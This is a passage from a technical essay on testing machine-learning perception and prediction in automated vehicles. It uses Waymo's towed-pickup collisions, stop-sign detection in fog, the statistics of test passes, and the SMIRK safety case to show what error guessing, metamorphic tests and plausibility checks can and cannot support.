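Waymo attributes the collisions to a wrong prediction of the pickup's motion. When a tow truck lifts a pickup by the rear, the pickup's front wheels stay on the road and trail behind. The wheels have to roll in the direction of travel, so if the driver left them turned by 20 degrees, the body sits at about 20 degrees to the road. With the wheels 4 m behind the hitch, the trailing end is then 1.4 m to one side. An ordinary trailer straightens out after a bend, but this pickup stayed at an angle.

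NHTSA (2024), the US road safety regulator, left out that detail when it summarised the problem as software that "may inaccurately predict the movement of a towed vehicle". A tester who had read only this summary might test ten ordinary tows and find nothing.

Waymo entered "not reported" in the field for the cause, so outsiders have to guess which assumption failed and whether a learned component made it. The software may have expected the pickup to travel along the line of its own body, or to swing back into line behind the tow truck. The trailing end was in the Waymo car's lane and the hitch was further left, so under either assumption the lane would soon have been clear. The collisions therefore don't show which assumption was responsible. A third possibility, that the software expected the pickup to drive the way its headlights pointed, fits less well because the software would then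 have predicted an oncoming vehicle and the car would probably have braked.

Tests at several angles can separate the first two mechanisms. If the tow truck is travelling at 10 m/s and the software predicts two seconds ahead, the trailing end's predicted position is wrong by these amounts sideways:

| Angle of the pickup | Software expects motion along the body | Software expects the pickup to swing into line |
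|---|---|---|
| 5° | 1.7 m | 0.3 m |
| 10° | 3.5 m | 0.7 m |
| 20° | 6.8 m | 1.4 m |
| 30° | 10.0 m | 2.0 m |

### A set of tests for the tow

Waymo reports that it tested its fix before releasing it but doesn't describe the tests, so the ones here are only an illustration.

The first test should reproduce the event. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2023), a third-party copy of Waymo's report on the later collision, gives a speed of 23 mph (about 10 m/s), clear weather and a time of 10:27 in the morning. It also records that the car was inside its operational design domain, so the team can't dismiss the case as out of scope. The other tests vary these conditions:

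| Condition | Values |
|---|---|
| Angle to the direction of travel | 0, 5, 10, 20 and 30 degrees |
| Type of tow | Pickup, small car or van with its rear wheels lifted; trailer with a steered rear axle |
| Distance at which the tow comes into view | 20, 40 and 80 m |
| Light | Day, low sun, night |

This gives 5 × 4 × 3 × 3 = 180 combinations, or 360 if the team also tries both sides of the road. A simulator can run them all, but that is too many for a test track. Pairwise testing reduces the number by requiring only that every pair of values occur together at least once. There are 20 pairs of angle and tow type, so the team needs at least 20 tests, and a suitable choice of distances and lights covers all the other pairs in the same 20. These tests may miss a failure that occurs only when a steep angle, a small car and darkness combine, so the team should add any such combination it suspects.

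The pass criterion depends on whether the test covers the prediction or the whole car. If the car normally leaves a gap of 1 m beside other vehicles, the prediction might pass when its sideways error stays below 0.5 m, which preserves half the gap. The whole car might pass if it stays behind the tow or overtakes it with at least 0.5 m to spare, and never has to brake harder than 4 m/s².

Some tests should also check that a fix has not created a new problem. If the software learns to predict that every angled trailer will stay at its angle, it will mispredict an ordinary caravan coming out of a bend. The test set therefore needs a few such caravans, as well as a pickup carried backwards on a flatbed lorry.

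### A rule that would reject the real pickup

Plausibility checks also need test cases based on the suspected failure. For example, the front and back of a vehicle look alike to a sensor from some directions, so a network may report a car as facing the wrong way. Engineers might catch this error by assuming that vehicles move the way they face and rejecting any report in which the heading and the direction of motion differ by more than 15 degrees.

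The pickup in the 20-degree test faces 160 degrees away from its direction of motion, so the rule rejects a correct report. If the car discards the whole report, it has no record of an object partly in its lane, which is worse than predicting the object's path badly. Engineers may have foreseen reversing cars and also allowed headings within 15 degrees of exactly backwards. This version of the rule accepts the pickup at 0, 5 and 10 degrees and still rejects it at 20 and 30, so a single test at 10 degrees would miss the problem.

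In this test, the tester supplies the pickup's true position, speed and heading at all five angles. The check passes if the pickup stays in the list of objects that the braking function uses. The software may mark the heading as doubtful, as long as it keeps the position and speed.

A second test supplies an ordinary car whose heading flips for a single report, and the check must flag the flip. Without this test, the team could pass the first one by switching the rule off. A better rule can pass both tests because, unlike the car, the towed pickup keeps the same heading from report to report and has a tow truck just in front of it moving at the same speed.

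### Stop signs in fog

The tow tests have no published results, but Hawkins works through an example as far as verification, using a detector that finds stop signs in camera images. The designers start from the number of missed signs that is tolerable per 1,000 miles. They combine this with the car's top speed and its braking on a poor road to derive the requirement mentioned earlier, that the detector find stop signs in 95 per cent of frames within 80 metres. The detector must also place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

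A third requirement, on false detections, has an ambiguous pass criterion. Where no stop sign exists, the detector must not detect one "with a probability > 99% per frame". This could mean that more than 99 per cent of such frames must be free of false signs, or that the detector may not report a false sign with more than 99 per cent confidence. Under the second reading, a detector could report a false sign in every frame at 98 per cent confidence and still pass.

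Hawkins then combines the three requirements into one minimum score, a mean average precision of 0.90. Precision is the share of reported signs that are real, and recall is the share of real signs that the detector reports. When testers lower the confidence required to report a sign, recall rises and precision usually falls. Average precision is the mean precision over the range of recall, and mean average precision is the mean of these values over the classes of sign.

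The score counts a detection as correct if the reported box overlaps the true box enough, where overlap means the area the boxes share divided by the area they cover together. Overlap is only loosely related to the error in the estimated distance. Through a lens with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a stop sign 0.75 m wide and 40 m away appears about 19 pixels wide. A box one pixel too wide and one pixel too tall still overlaps the true box by 90 per cent, which most scoring rules accept, but a distance calculated from the size of that box would be 2 m too short.

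Hawkins would justify the threshold by showing that a box with too little overlap also breaks the 1.2 m limit. The safety argument depends on the converse, which is that every box breaking the limit has too little overlap to count as correct.

An average can also hide failure on the cases that testers guessed. Suppose a test set has 10,000 frames, and 200 of them show a half-hidden sign in fog at dusk. If the detector misses all 200 and finds the sign in 97 per cent of the others, it succeeds in 9,506 frames, or 95.06 per cent, and passes. Averaging over signs can hide failures too. With 100 signs of 100 frames each, a detector that misses 5 frames of every sign scores 95 per cent, and the car still stops at every sign. A detector that misses 5 signs entirely gets the same score, but the car drives past them.

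The team therefore needs a separate score for each group of guessed cases, and a criterion for each sign as well as each frame. Hawkins partly meets this need by requiring the score of 0.90 to hold over stated ranges of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obscuration and damage to the sign. The listed levels form 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations, and Hawkins also requires data on each viable one. The example's dataset has about 52,000 images of 43 classes of sign. If the classes were equally common, about 1,200 images would show stop signs, fewer than one per combination.

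Testers use error guessing to choose which combinations get more attention. In the example, experts add images with feature combinations that have troubled human drivers or earlier automated systems, such as fog with an obscured sign in low light. Where they can't get real images, they alter existing ones. Fog is a particular concern because of the camera, so the testers add increasing amounts of artificial haze until the score falls below 0.90. The chosen model scores at least 0.90 up to a haze level of 0.5.

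That figure is hard to use. The haze scale has arbitrary units, so the team has to convert 0.5 into a visibility in metres before it can tell whether the car will meet thicker fog. The score of 0.90 also doesn't show whether the detector matches a competent human driver in fog, which is the goal in the example. If the detector fails within the operational design domain, Hawkins suggests options such as limiting the system to a certain level of fog.

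### How many passes are enough

If a detector fails on a guessed case with probability p, and the tests are independent, the chance that n tests all pass is

(1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 5 per cent, the chance is 5.1 per cent for 58 tests and 4.8 per cent for 59. So 59 passes without a failure support the claim that the failure rate is below 5 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. A detector with a failure rate of 5 per cent or more would get through all 59 less than once in 20 attempts. Stronger claims need many more tests:

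| Claimed failure rate, at 95% confidence | Passes needed without a failure |
|---|---|
| Below 5% | 59 |
| Below 1% | 299 |
| Below 0.1% | 2,995 |

If the team will accept one failure, it needs 93 tests to support the 5 per cent claim, and it has to decide this before testing. Testing 59 signs for each of Hawkins's 1,728 combinations would take about 102,000 signs, so this approach is only practical for a short list of guesses.

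The frames of one sign are not independent tests. A car travelling at 15 m/s covers the last 80 m before a sign in 5.3 seconds and records about 53 frames at ten a second. Two signs would supply more than 100 frames, but if a branch hides one of the signs, it does so in nearly all of that sign's frames. A standard formula gives a rough idea of how much the frames are worth:

effective number = number of frames / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

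Here m is the number of frames per sign, and ρ measures how similar the results within one sign are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). For 20 signs with 53 frames each and ρ = 0.8, the 1,060 frames provide about as much information as 25 independent frames.

Counting signs is simpler. A sign could pass if, for example, the detector finds it in at least 10 of the 20 frames the car records between 80 and 50 m. Even then, 59 signs filmed in the same fog on the same morning have a lot in common, and 59 altered copies of one photograph count as only one sign. The two collisions in Phoenix involved the same pickup, probably at the same angle, within minutes of each other, so they count for little more than one as evidence of how often such a failure occurs.

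Retesting also weakens the result. If developers retrain the network on the images it failed, those images can no longer count as tests, and the team has to collect new ones. Even with new images, a team that keeps retesting will eventually get a pass by chance. A detector that fails on 5 per cent of images has a 39 per cent chance of getting through at least one of ten fresh sets of 59 images without a failure, even if none of the repairs between sets improved it. The team should therefore record every attempt.

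The result comes only from the kind of case the team sampled, so it may not carry over to ordinary driving.

### Missing labels

A team has to notice that foggy scenes are missing before it can sample them. Sahu and Carlan ran an early experiment on finding such gaps. In their procedure, a team chooses a measure of data quality, adds test images until the set reaches a target on that measure, and checks whether the network's score has fallen. A lower score suggests that the new images have exposed a weakness.

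They first tried this on a network that recognises stop signs, using a public set of German traffic signs. The network missed 3.33 per cent of the stop signs in the original images. The labelled conditions did not include snow, so they added synthetic snow to the images. The network then missed 32.6 per cent of the stop signs.

The other network took images from the front of a train and assigned each pixel to a class, such as rail, road or vegetation. Its score was the mean intersection over union, which applies the overlap formula for boxes to the pixels of each class and averages the results. To measure how well the test images covered the railway environment, Sahu and Carlan counted the pairs of labels that appeared together in at least one image. The images covered 712 of 714 pairs, but the only weather labels were sunny, rainy and cloudy. When Sahu and Carlan added synthetic fog to all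 the test images, the score fell from 57.68 to 43.87 per cent.

The coverage figure was correct, but it only measured coverage of the conditions the team had listed. Adding "fog" as a label would have created new pairs, such as fog with a tram track, and none of them would have been covered. Guide words or an experienced train driver can help find such missing conditions, which a coverage tool can't detect. The measure is also easy to satisfy, since one image is enough to cover a pair.

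A fall in the score is weak evidence by itself, because almost any damage to an image lowers it. Random noise reduced the rail network's score to about 5 per cent. Sahu and Carlan synthesised images to produce unusual patterns of neuron activity, and these made the sign network miss 98.33 per cent of the stop signs. But such images may not look like anything on a road. Someone has to confirm that a person could still do the task and that the condition could occur in the operational design domain. Sahu and Carlan recommend checking deliberately misleading images against the operational design domain, and leave open whether synthetic data can replace collected data.

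They also added a monitor that rejects images that produce unfamiliar activity in the network. The network missed only 7.9 per cent of the signs in the snowy images that remained. However, the paper doesn't report how many images the monitor rejected. If it rejects most images in snow, the car needs another way to find stop signs.

The paper contains several small inconsistencies. It describes a process with four steps in the text and five in the results. It reports that the rate of missed signs "dropped" to 32.6 per cent, although the rate rose. The rail network's score with noise is 4.83 per cent in one place and 4.93 in another, and its score without added noise or fog is either 57.68 or 57.89. For images altered so that the network classifies them as stop signs, the result with the monitor is a false positive rate of 22.5 per cent in the table and a false negative rate of 22.4 per cent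 in the text. This last inconsistency is the most awkward because it leaves the type of error unclear. None of them changes the main finding about snow and fog.

### Testing the dataset

A team can also apply error guessing to the dataset itself. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) applies all four of ISO's methods for deriving test cases to datasets. For example, one test case for a requirement of at least 10,000 fully annotated images is a set of 11,000 images with only 9,500 annotated, which must fail.

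For error guessing, Abbaspour and colleagues choose a well-known weakness of camera systems, which is mistaking shadows for obstacles. They create synthetic images with such shadows and look for real recordings in which shadows have caused problems. In their case study, a simulator or a generative model produces dangerous scenes with shadows, which they add to the test data. They report no measurements, so they have argued for the method's value here but not demonstrated it.

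The case study also changes the suspected failure, from shadows that look like obstacles to pedestrians who are hard to see in strong light and shade. Mistaking a shadow for an obstacle makes a car brake for nothing. A test for this error uses images of shadows on an empty road and passes if the network reports nothing. Missing a pedestrian may make the car hit someone, and testing for that requires images with a person in the shadow, whom the network must report to pass.

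Another of their requirements, that annotated pedestrians in the dataset be at most 70 per cent hidden, could work against error guessing. This may be sensible for training data, because annotators have trouble drawing a box around a person they can barely see. But in a test set, it would exclude a child with only her head showing above the bonnet of a parked car, which is one of the first cases an experienced tester would add.

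A dataset check shows only that the right images are present. Evidence that the system meets its safety requirements can come only from running the network on those images, so Abbaspour and colleagues go too far when they describe the added shadow scenes themselves as such evidence.

### Pass criteria without ground truth

When a recording has no measured distances, testers can use plausibility rules as pass criteria. They can compare the outputs for related inputs or check the outputs from a single recording against each other.

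Comparing outputs for related inputs is called metamorphic testing. The rule that connects the outputs, called a metamorphic relation, can be an equivariant or invariant of the kind described earlier. Salay and Czarnecki give the general form for a network F:

F(g(I)) = g′(F(I))

I is the original image, g is the change to the image and g′ is the expected change to the output. If g adds snow, for example, an object's class should stay the same, so g′ changes nothing.

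Which failures a test can find depends on how the tester changes the input. Suppose the example network reports 30 m for a pedestrian crouching at 15 m. If the tester mirrors the image, the network will probably report 30 m again and pass. If the tester doubles the size of the image, the network may report 15 m, which also passes because the distance should halve. A better test would use two photographs of the same person, first standing and then crouching on the same spot. The two distances should be equal, so reports of 15 m and 30 m fail, and the tester doesn't need to measure the true distance.

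Language models can suggest relations. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence with Human Expertise* (2025) lists some that ChatGPT proposed for vehicle perception, including changes to brightness, background and scale, partial occlusion and added objects. These relations are reasonable starting points but need limits. For example, changing the brightness should not change the detected objects, but this can't hold once the image is almost black.

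*AutoMT* (2025) describes a system that uses language models to derive relations from traffic rules for testing networks that output steering and speed. Three specialists rated whether each relation matched its rule. This check is useful, but a relation can match its rule and still be too weak to expose an error.

Metamorphic relations can also help sort the results of automatic test generation, which tends to produce failures that no system could have avoided. *Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (2025) describes how Han and Zhou used these relations to separate genuine faults from false ones among generated edge cases.

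*Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models* (Kang, Raghavan et al., 2020) offers a simple framework for rules about a single recording. A model assertion is a short function that reads a model's inputs and outputs and returns a severity score, which is zero if it finds nothing wrong. One assertion looks for objects that flicker in and out of a video. Another projects lidar boxes onto the camera image and counts those that no camera box overlaps. A third, for a network that diagnoses an irregular heartbeat from an electrocardiogram, checks that the output does not switch rapidly back and forth, because a medical guideline requires at least 30 seconds of signal before a diagnosis.

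People checked 50 randomly chosen alarms for each assertion, and 88 to 100 per cent were real errors, depending on the assertion. With samples this small, the true rate behind the 88 per cent could be anywhere from about 76 to 95 per cent. The model made many of the errors with very high confidence, so a test that looked only for low confidence would have missed them. But these percentages don't measure how many errors the assertions missed. An assertion that finds only 50 of 1,000 errors and raises no false alarms also scores 100 per cent.

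Testers can use an assertion, like any plausibility check, to detect failures but not to confirm that outputs are correct. If they run the network on 59 independent recordings of crouching people and no assertion raises an alarm, the result supports an alarm rate below 5 per cent, but the rate of wrong distances could be far higher. Kang and colleagues recommend training the network on corrections generated from an assertion as a low-effort way to improve a model. This can weaken the assertion as a test, because the network may learn to avoid the alarm without getting the distance right. The team should therefore keep some assertions for testing only.

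Predictions are easier to check, because the recording soon shows where the object actually went. For the towed pickup, an assertion could compare each predicted position with the one the car measures two seconds later. A single large error is normal, since drivers change their minds, but ten in a row in the same direction suggest that the software is modelling the object wrongly. Searching recordings for such runs might find unusual tows that no car has hit yet.

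### Real, staged, simulated and altered images

Each way of obtaining test images has its own weaknesses:

| Source | Ground truth | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real recordings | Needs a second sensor or annotators | Every detail is genuine | Guessed cases are scarce, and nobody can repeat them exactly |
| Staged scenes | Testers measure it beforehand | Real objects in chosen conditions, with data from all sensors | Expensive, and few locations or people |
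| Simulation | Exact | Thousands of repeatable and dangerous scenes | The network may respond differently to artificial images |
| Altered images | Comes from the original image | Cheap, and changes one thing at a time | The change may look wrong, and data from other sensors stays the same |

Abbaspour and colleagues found a similar trade-off in their survey of datasets and simulators. The large public driving datasets have good documentation of calibration and labelling, but few have explicit targets for the conditions they cover. Simulators make tests repeatable and provide exact ground truth, but how well their scenes represent real roads depends on the user's configuration.

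Adding artificial fog to a photograph can produce a misleading test case. In real fog with a visibility of 100 m, a sign 20 m away keeps about 55 per cent of its contrast, while one 80 m away keeps about 9 per cent. A program that spreads the same haze over the whole image makes the near sign too hard to see or the distant one too easy. To avoid this, the program needs the distance of every object, which an ordinary photograph doesn't contain.

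Hawkins's example uses mathematical models for fog and generative AI for rain and glare, and people check a random sample of the generated images. A stronger check would compare the detector's results on real and artificial fog. The team could photograph 50 signs in real fog and again on a clear day, add artificial fog to the clear images, and run the detector on both foggy sets. If it misses 10 per cent of the signs in real fog and 30 per cent in artificial fog, the artificial fog is too harsh. If the figures are reversed, the artificial fog is too mild, and a pass on the altered images is little evidence that the detector works in real fog.

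The sources work best in sequence. For the towed pickup, the team could run all 180 combinations in a simulator, then repeat the worst few on a test track, along with some that the simulated car handled easily. If the real car also fails the hard ones and passes the easy ones, the team has some reason to trust the simulator on the rest.

The track tests should use the production camera in its normal position. Salay and Czarnecki keep ISO 26262's requirement that the test environment match the target environment as closely as possible, and they expect a learned component to be even more sensitive than ordinary software to differences between the two. A simulated pickup with a perfectly clean outline, or a camera mounted 20 cm too high, may change the result.

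## What the results can support in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. For the example car, the main claim might be that it brakes for pedestrians on town roads by day at least as reliably as a stated target requires. The team divides this into smaller claims until a test result can support each one. It is easy to go wrong at that last step by attaching a result to a claim that is wider than the test:

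| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The network passes a guessed test with a crouching pedestrian | The team examined this suspicion and found no failure in this case | How often the network fails in use |
| It passes 59 independent tests drawn at random from encounters with crouching people | It fails with fewer than 5% of crouching people | How it does with anyone else |
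| It passes 2,995 encounters drawn at random from ordinary driving | It fails in fewer than 0.1% of encounters | How it does with any rare group |
| A check catches nine of 12 unrelated recorded errors | It catches somewhere between 43 and 95% of such errors | Whether it catches other kinds of error |

When a test comes from error guessing, a failure is easier to interpret than a pass. If the network reports a distance of 30 m for a person crouching at 15 m, it does not handle all crouching people correctly, regardless of why the testers chose that example. A pass might mean that the suspicion behind the test was wrong, that retraining removed the weakness, or that the testers picked an easy example.

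A passed test still lets the team claim in its safety case that it knew about a failure in earlier systems, worked out which conditions could cause it, tested them and did not find the failure. An assessor can check that claim against the record for each guess. A manufacturer that never tested for a failure described in a published accident report would struggle to defend its safety case.

### Difficult cases and typical cases

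Guessed cases are deliberately difficult, so estimating the failure rate in use requires a separate sample that represents operating conditions. Wiesbrock argues that a promise such as 99.9 per cent accuracy has no clear meaning until someone specifies how often each situation occurs where the system will operate.

A representative sample often leaves out the dangerous case. Suppose one pedestrian encounter in 5,000 involves a person crouching within braking range, and the network misjudges all of these people but no one else. It then fails in 0.02 per cent of encounters. A random sample of 2,995 encounters has a 55 per cent chance of including no crouching person, in which case the network passes every test.

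The resulting claim of a failure rate below 0.1 per cent would be true, but a fleet that meets a million pedestrians a day would still misjudge 200 of them. A larger sample would only confirm the low average. An experienced tester could find the same weakness in an afternoon by having a colleague crouch.

Error guessing can cover only the situations that experts imagine. A recording of ordinary traffic can contain a posture, a vehicle or a reflection that nobody on the team would have thought of, though whether it does is partly luck.

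A braking system needs both random tests and error-guessing tests, and the team should report their results separately. Pooling 1,000 random encounters with 1,000 guessed ones gives a failure rate that matches neither the rate on the road nor the rate in difficult cases.

### Giving a guess a frequency

Engineers can connect the two by guessing the situation and then sampling within it. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes the method behind BMW's first eyes-off driving system, which works in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. The numbers in the paper's examples are illustrative.

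One of the engineers' hazard scenarios is a stationary vehicle that partly blocks the lane. A development fleet encounters this too rarely to collect many examples, so the engineers re-enact it 1,000 times on a test track. They draw the car's speed and the other vehicle's position and angle at random from a statistical model of fleet data, rather than choosing difficult values, so the 1,000 trials represent the scenario as it occurs on the road.

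The engineers then combine the results with a model of the car and of injuries in a simulation, and multiply by how often the scenario occurs:

injury rate = scenarios per hour × probability of injury in the scenario

At 0.02 scenarios per hour and an injury probability of 0.000056 per scenario, the rate is about 1.1 injuries per million hours. In the example, this is roughly ten times the permitted rate, so the design has to change. This calculation weights each guessed scenario by its frequency and its harm.

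Experts also suggest which conditions might matter within a scenario, and Werling and colleagues test those suggestions. In an example with made-up data, a team suspects that four factors affect how far away a car's sensor detects another vehicle: the other vehicle's sideways position, its angle, the car's own speed and rain. In 100 trials, the team changes one factor at a time and finds effects only from position and speed. It then tries all 16 combinations of high and low values six times each. These 96 trials show that angle matters too, but only at high speed. The effect did not appear in the first trials because they varied the angle only at low speed.

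A tester who tries a crouching person in daylight and a standing person at dusk can miss a weakness that appears only with a crouching person at dusk. Testing all combinations of the listed factors helps, but no arrangement of tests will reveal a factor that nobody listed.

Testing components separately can also reduce the amount of data needed. Suppose a car brakes when at least two of its three sensors detect a pedestrian, and in 1,000 representative encounters the sensors miss none, one and two pedestrians. Werling and colleagues estimate each failure probability as

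(failures + 1) / (encounters + 2)

A sensor with no recorded failures therefore still has an estimated failure probability of about 1 in 1,000. The probability that at least two sensors fail together is about 1.1 in 100,000. Testing the car as a single unit would take about 100,000 encounters without a failure to reach the same estimate.

This holds only if the sensors have no shared cause of error. A cause that blinded two of them once in 10,000 encounters would make the car fail about ten times as often as calculated, and would have a 90 per cent chance of not appearing in the 1,000 encounters. Werling and colleagues therefore model known shared causes explicitly, but engineers first have to identify those causes by error guessing.

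Wiesbrock proposes describing the whole operational design domain in this way. A team lists everything that may occur in it, such as types of track, signals, weather and road users, and gives each a probability. The team also states how these depend on one another; for example, people carry umbrellas more often when it rains. Software then draws test cases according to these probabilities.

The same description can give existing tests a new weight:

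failure rate in use = sum over all classes of (share of encounters × failure rate in the class)

Suppose a test set contains 500 upright and 500 crouching pedestrians, and the network fails on one upright pedestrian and 150 crouching ones. Its raw failure rate is 15.1 per cent. If one in 5,000 pedestrians encountered on the road is crouching, the failure rate weighted by how often each posture occurs is about 0.206 per cent, of which crouching pedestrians contribute only 0.006 percentage points.

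Weighting the failure rates works only if the cases tested in each class are typical of it. If the testers photographed the 500 crouching people at dusk beside parked vans because those conditions seemed hardest, the 30 per cent failure rate applies only to those conditions. Wiesbrock would keep dividing the classes until the network is equally likely to fail on any case within a class, though he admits this can hardly be done systematically. Every class that occurs in use also needs some tests, because a class with no results has no failure rate to weight.

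Even though the weighted rate is low, the detector should also have to meet its target for crouching people separately, especially since many of them will be children. Wiesbrock applies the same rule in an example about fairness, where a detector misses people with dark skin 200 times as often as people with light skin and still roughly meets its target on average. He would require it to meet the target for each group.

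People write the model's list of possible situations, so a situation that nobody imagined gets a probability of zero. This makes sampling from the model weaker evidence than sampling from real traffic, even if the software draws a million cases. Wiesbrock reports only exploratory use of the proposed method in a railway project, and an in-depth trial and a comparison with conventional methods are still to come.

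### How many errors get past the checks

A plausibility check enters the argument through a short calculation:

residual rate = error rate × (1 − share detected)

If the network makes 100 dangerous distance errors per million kilometres and the checks detect 76 per cent of them, the residual rate is 100 × 0.24 = 24 per million kilometres.

The calculation is simple, but it holds only under several conditions:

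- **The errors must be real ones, in the proportions that occur on the road.** A share measured on injected errors can be far too high.
- **The error rate and the share must cover the same conditions.** Suppose 60 of the 100 errors happen in fog, where the check detects half, and 40 in clear air, where it detects 95 per cent. Then 32 errors remain. A team that measured the share only in clear air would claim five.
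- **"Detected" must mean that the car became safe in time.** An alarm half a second before the impact belongs with the missed errors.
- **The team must count the harm from false alarms separately.** The residual rate leaves out a crash that happens because the car braked for nothing.

The team also has to include the uncertainty in the residual rate. If the only evidence is that the check caught nine of 12 recorded errors, the residual rate could be anywhere from 5 to 57 per cent of the error rate, so the safety case should give that range rather than the single figure of 25 per cent.

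### The SMIRK safety case

Complete safety cases for learned components are rarely public, so *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* is still useful despite dating from 2022. SMIRK runs only in a simulator, and its developers warn against using it in a real vehicle.

In SMIRK, a radar finds an object that the car will hit within four seconds, and a network decides whether the camera image shows a pedestrian there. The safety case follows AMLAS, a method from the University of York for arguing that a learned component is safe. It has six stages and calls for 34 documents:

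1. **Scope:** what the component must do for the car, and in which operational design domain.
2. **Requirements:** the same demands as measurable targets.
3. **Data:** why the images are relevant, complete, balanced and accurate.
4. **Training:** why the developers chose this model, and how it did in their own tests.
5. **Verification:** how it did on images that played no part in development.
6. **Deployment:** how the whole system behaved, and how it responds to known errors.

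The requirements limit the claim to people in an upright pose, so a failure involving a crouching pedestrian would not refute the safety case. This limit is honest and acceptable for a demonstration. For a real car, someone would have to argue that people don't crouch, sit or lie on the roads where it drives.

SMIRK's main safeguard is a monitor that rejects unfamiliar images. It is an autoencoder, a network trained to compress an image and rebuild it. It rebuilds familiar images well, so a large difference between the original and the copy suggests something unlike the training data. On the verification images, the results were as follows:

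| Measure | Requirement | Network alone | With monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images within 80 m with a correct detection | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Images within 50 m with a missed pedestrian | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Sequences of five images with two or more misses | At most 1% as first written, 3% in the results | 0.13% | 2.3% |

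The network alone produced too many false detections. The monitor caught 93 per cent of them, reducing the count from 330 to 23 in 158,066 images. The residual formula gives 0.21 per cent × 0.07, or about 0.015 per cent, which meets the requirement.

The formula leaves out the correct detections that the monitor also rejected, which raised the number of missed pedestrians from 210 to 2,972. SMIRK lost nine correct detections for every false one it avoided. The trade-off was worse than this ratio suggests, because about half of the 330 false detections were children whom the network had found but outlined badly, and braking for them would have been right.

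The developers' hazard analysis explains why they might accept this. The driver can still brake if SMIRK misses a pedestrian, but can do almost nothing if SMIRK brakes suddenly for no reason. The argument depends on an attentive driver and would fail for a car without one.

For the last row of the table, the requirement allows two or more misses in 1 per cent of sequences, but the results section compares the figure with 3 per cent. With the monitor switched on, SMIRK meets the 3 per cent limit but not the 1 per cent limit, yet the safety case concludes that all requirements are met.

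The averages also don't show that one figure, a male construction worker, accounted for 2,546 of the 2,762 additional misses in the published counts. All 2,762 were within 50 m. The training images showed adults only in casual and business clothes, so the monitor probably rejected him because he looked unfamiliar, as it was designed to do. He appears in about a third of the verification images. If his share is the same within 50 m, SMIRK missed him in about 9 per cent of the images that show him at that range, more than the 7 per cent allowed for pedestrians in general.

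Children are the most problematic group in the safety case. A tester using error guessing would have started with construction workers, because their unusual clothing is an obvious possible cause of errors and they spend their working day on the road.

SMIRK's developers chose the whole-system tests by combining conditions in pairs, without drawing on past failures. They ran 25 scenarios with pedestrians and 13 with simple shapes such as cones and cubes, then repeated them with small random changes. SMIRK braked for all 25 pedestrians and for none of the shapes. The car still hit two pedestrians who started only 15 and 20 m away, and it was moving at almost full speed when it hit one of them. Both tests count as passes because the criterion was that SMIRK should start braking.

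If the 25 scenarios were a random sample of the operational design domain, they would support a claim that SMIRK fails to brake in fewer than about 11 per cent of cases. They were not randomly sampled, so the results do not support even that claim. Cones and cubes also poorly represent the dogs, bins and road signs that a car meets, and the developers acknowledge that their simulator offers little variety in such objects.

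The safety case reports no separate results for the plausibility rules in the Rule Engine, so it does not show how many errors they caught. It includes a log of known weaknesses, which is where error-guessing tests that the component failed belong. One entry concerns pedestrians partly outside the image, and the counts show that SMIRK with its monitor missed 22 per cent of them.

### What to repeat after retraining

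Retraining a network on some images also changes how it handles others, so the team has to repeat all the guessed tests, including those the network passed, and the representative tests.

Replaying recordings makes this practical. Werling and colleagues save all sensor data and ground truth from their track experiments so that they can run new software on them without returning to the track. But the car in a recording cannot react to the new software. If the new network would have braked earlier, the recording still shows the car driving on, so the team has to repeat some tests of the whole vehicle in a simulator or on the track.

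Comparing total failures before and after retraining is not enough, because a lower total can hide new failures. Suppose the old network fails 40 of 1,000 recorded cases and the new one fails 30. If the old network passed 18 of those 30, retraining repaired 28 cases and broke 18. Testers should examine each of the 18, because together they may point to a new weakness, such as confusing cyclists with crouching pedestrians.

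The checks also need review. A rate check's boundary tests remain valid if its program hasn't changed, but the check's limits include an allowance for the network's normal error. If that error grows from 1 to 1.5 m, the allowance for two readings has to grow from 2 to 3 m, or false alarms will increase.

The share of errors that a check detects can change even when the check stays the same. Suppose the 100 errors per million kilometres consist of 80 sudden jumps and 20 doubled distances to crouching people, and the check detects 95 per cent of the jumps and none of the doubled distances. It catches 76 errors and misses 24. Retraining then removes 70 of the jumps. Of the remaining 30 errors, the check catches 9.5 and misses 20.5, so its share falls from 76 to 32 per cent. A team that kept using 76 per cent would claim a residual rate of 7.2 errors per million kilometres, when the true rate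 is 20.5, only slightly below the original 24.

Cases used for training no longer count as tests, because the network can learn their answers without learning the task. The same applies to near copies of those cases, such as neighbouring frames.

SMIRK's developers kept images from the same video in the same subset when they divided the development data, and used different human figures for development, internal testing and verification. Engineers from a company that had not built the network led the verification. Without the new figures, the problem with the construction worker might not have appeared.

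Developers can also learn about the tests indirectly. If they see the results after every attempt, they will keep the changes that happen to suit those tests. Werling and colleagues therefore recommend restricting the development team's access to validation data.

That conflicts with error guessing, which is supposed to help developers repair what testers find. A reasonable compromise is to divide the cases for each guess before the first test, with different people and places in each part. Developers get one part and a description of the suspected mechanism. Testers keep the other part and use it sparingly.

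### Learning from alarms and incidents

Once cars are on the road, each alarm is a possible source of new guesses. An engineer who reviews the recording might reach one of these conclusions:

| Cause of the alarm | What to do |
|---|---|
| The network was wrong | Propose a mechanism, add test cases and look for related conditions |
| The estimate was right and the limit was wrong | Revise the limit and repeat the tests of the check |
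| A sensor had moved or failed | Repair it and look for the same fault in similar cars |
| The car had left its operational design domain | Find out why the function was still active |

Widening a limit is the easiest way to stop false alarms, but it can also let real errors through. Suppose the check on the position of a pedestrian's feet keeps rejecting correct distances where the road slopes downhill. Widening the limit everywhere would stop the alarms, but the check might then accept an estimate that doubles the distance to a crouching person on a flat road. Using the slope from a map would stop the alarms and let fewer real errors through. In either case, the team should replay all the real errors that the old limit caught before releasing the new one.

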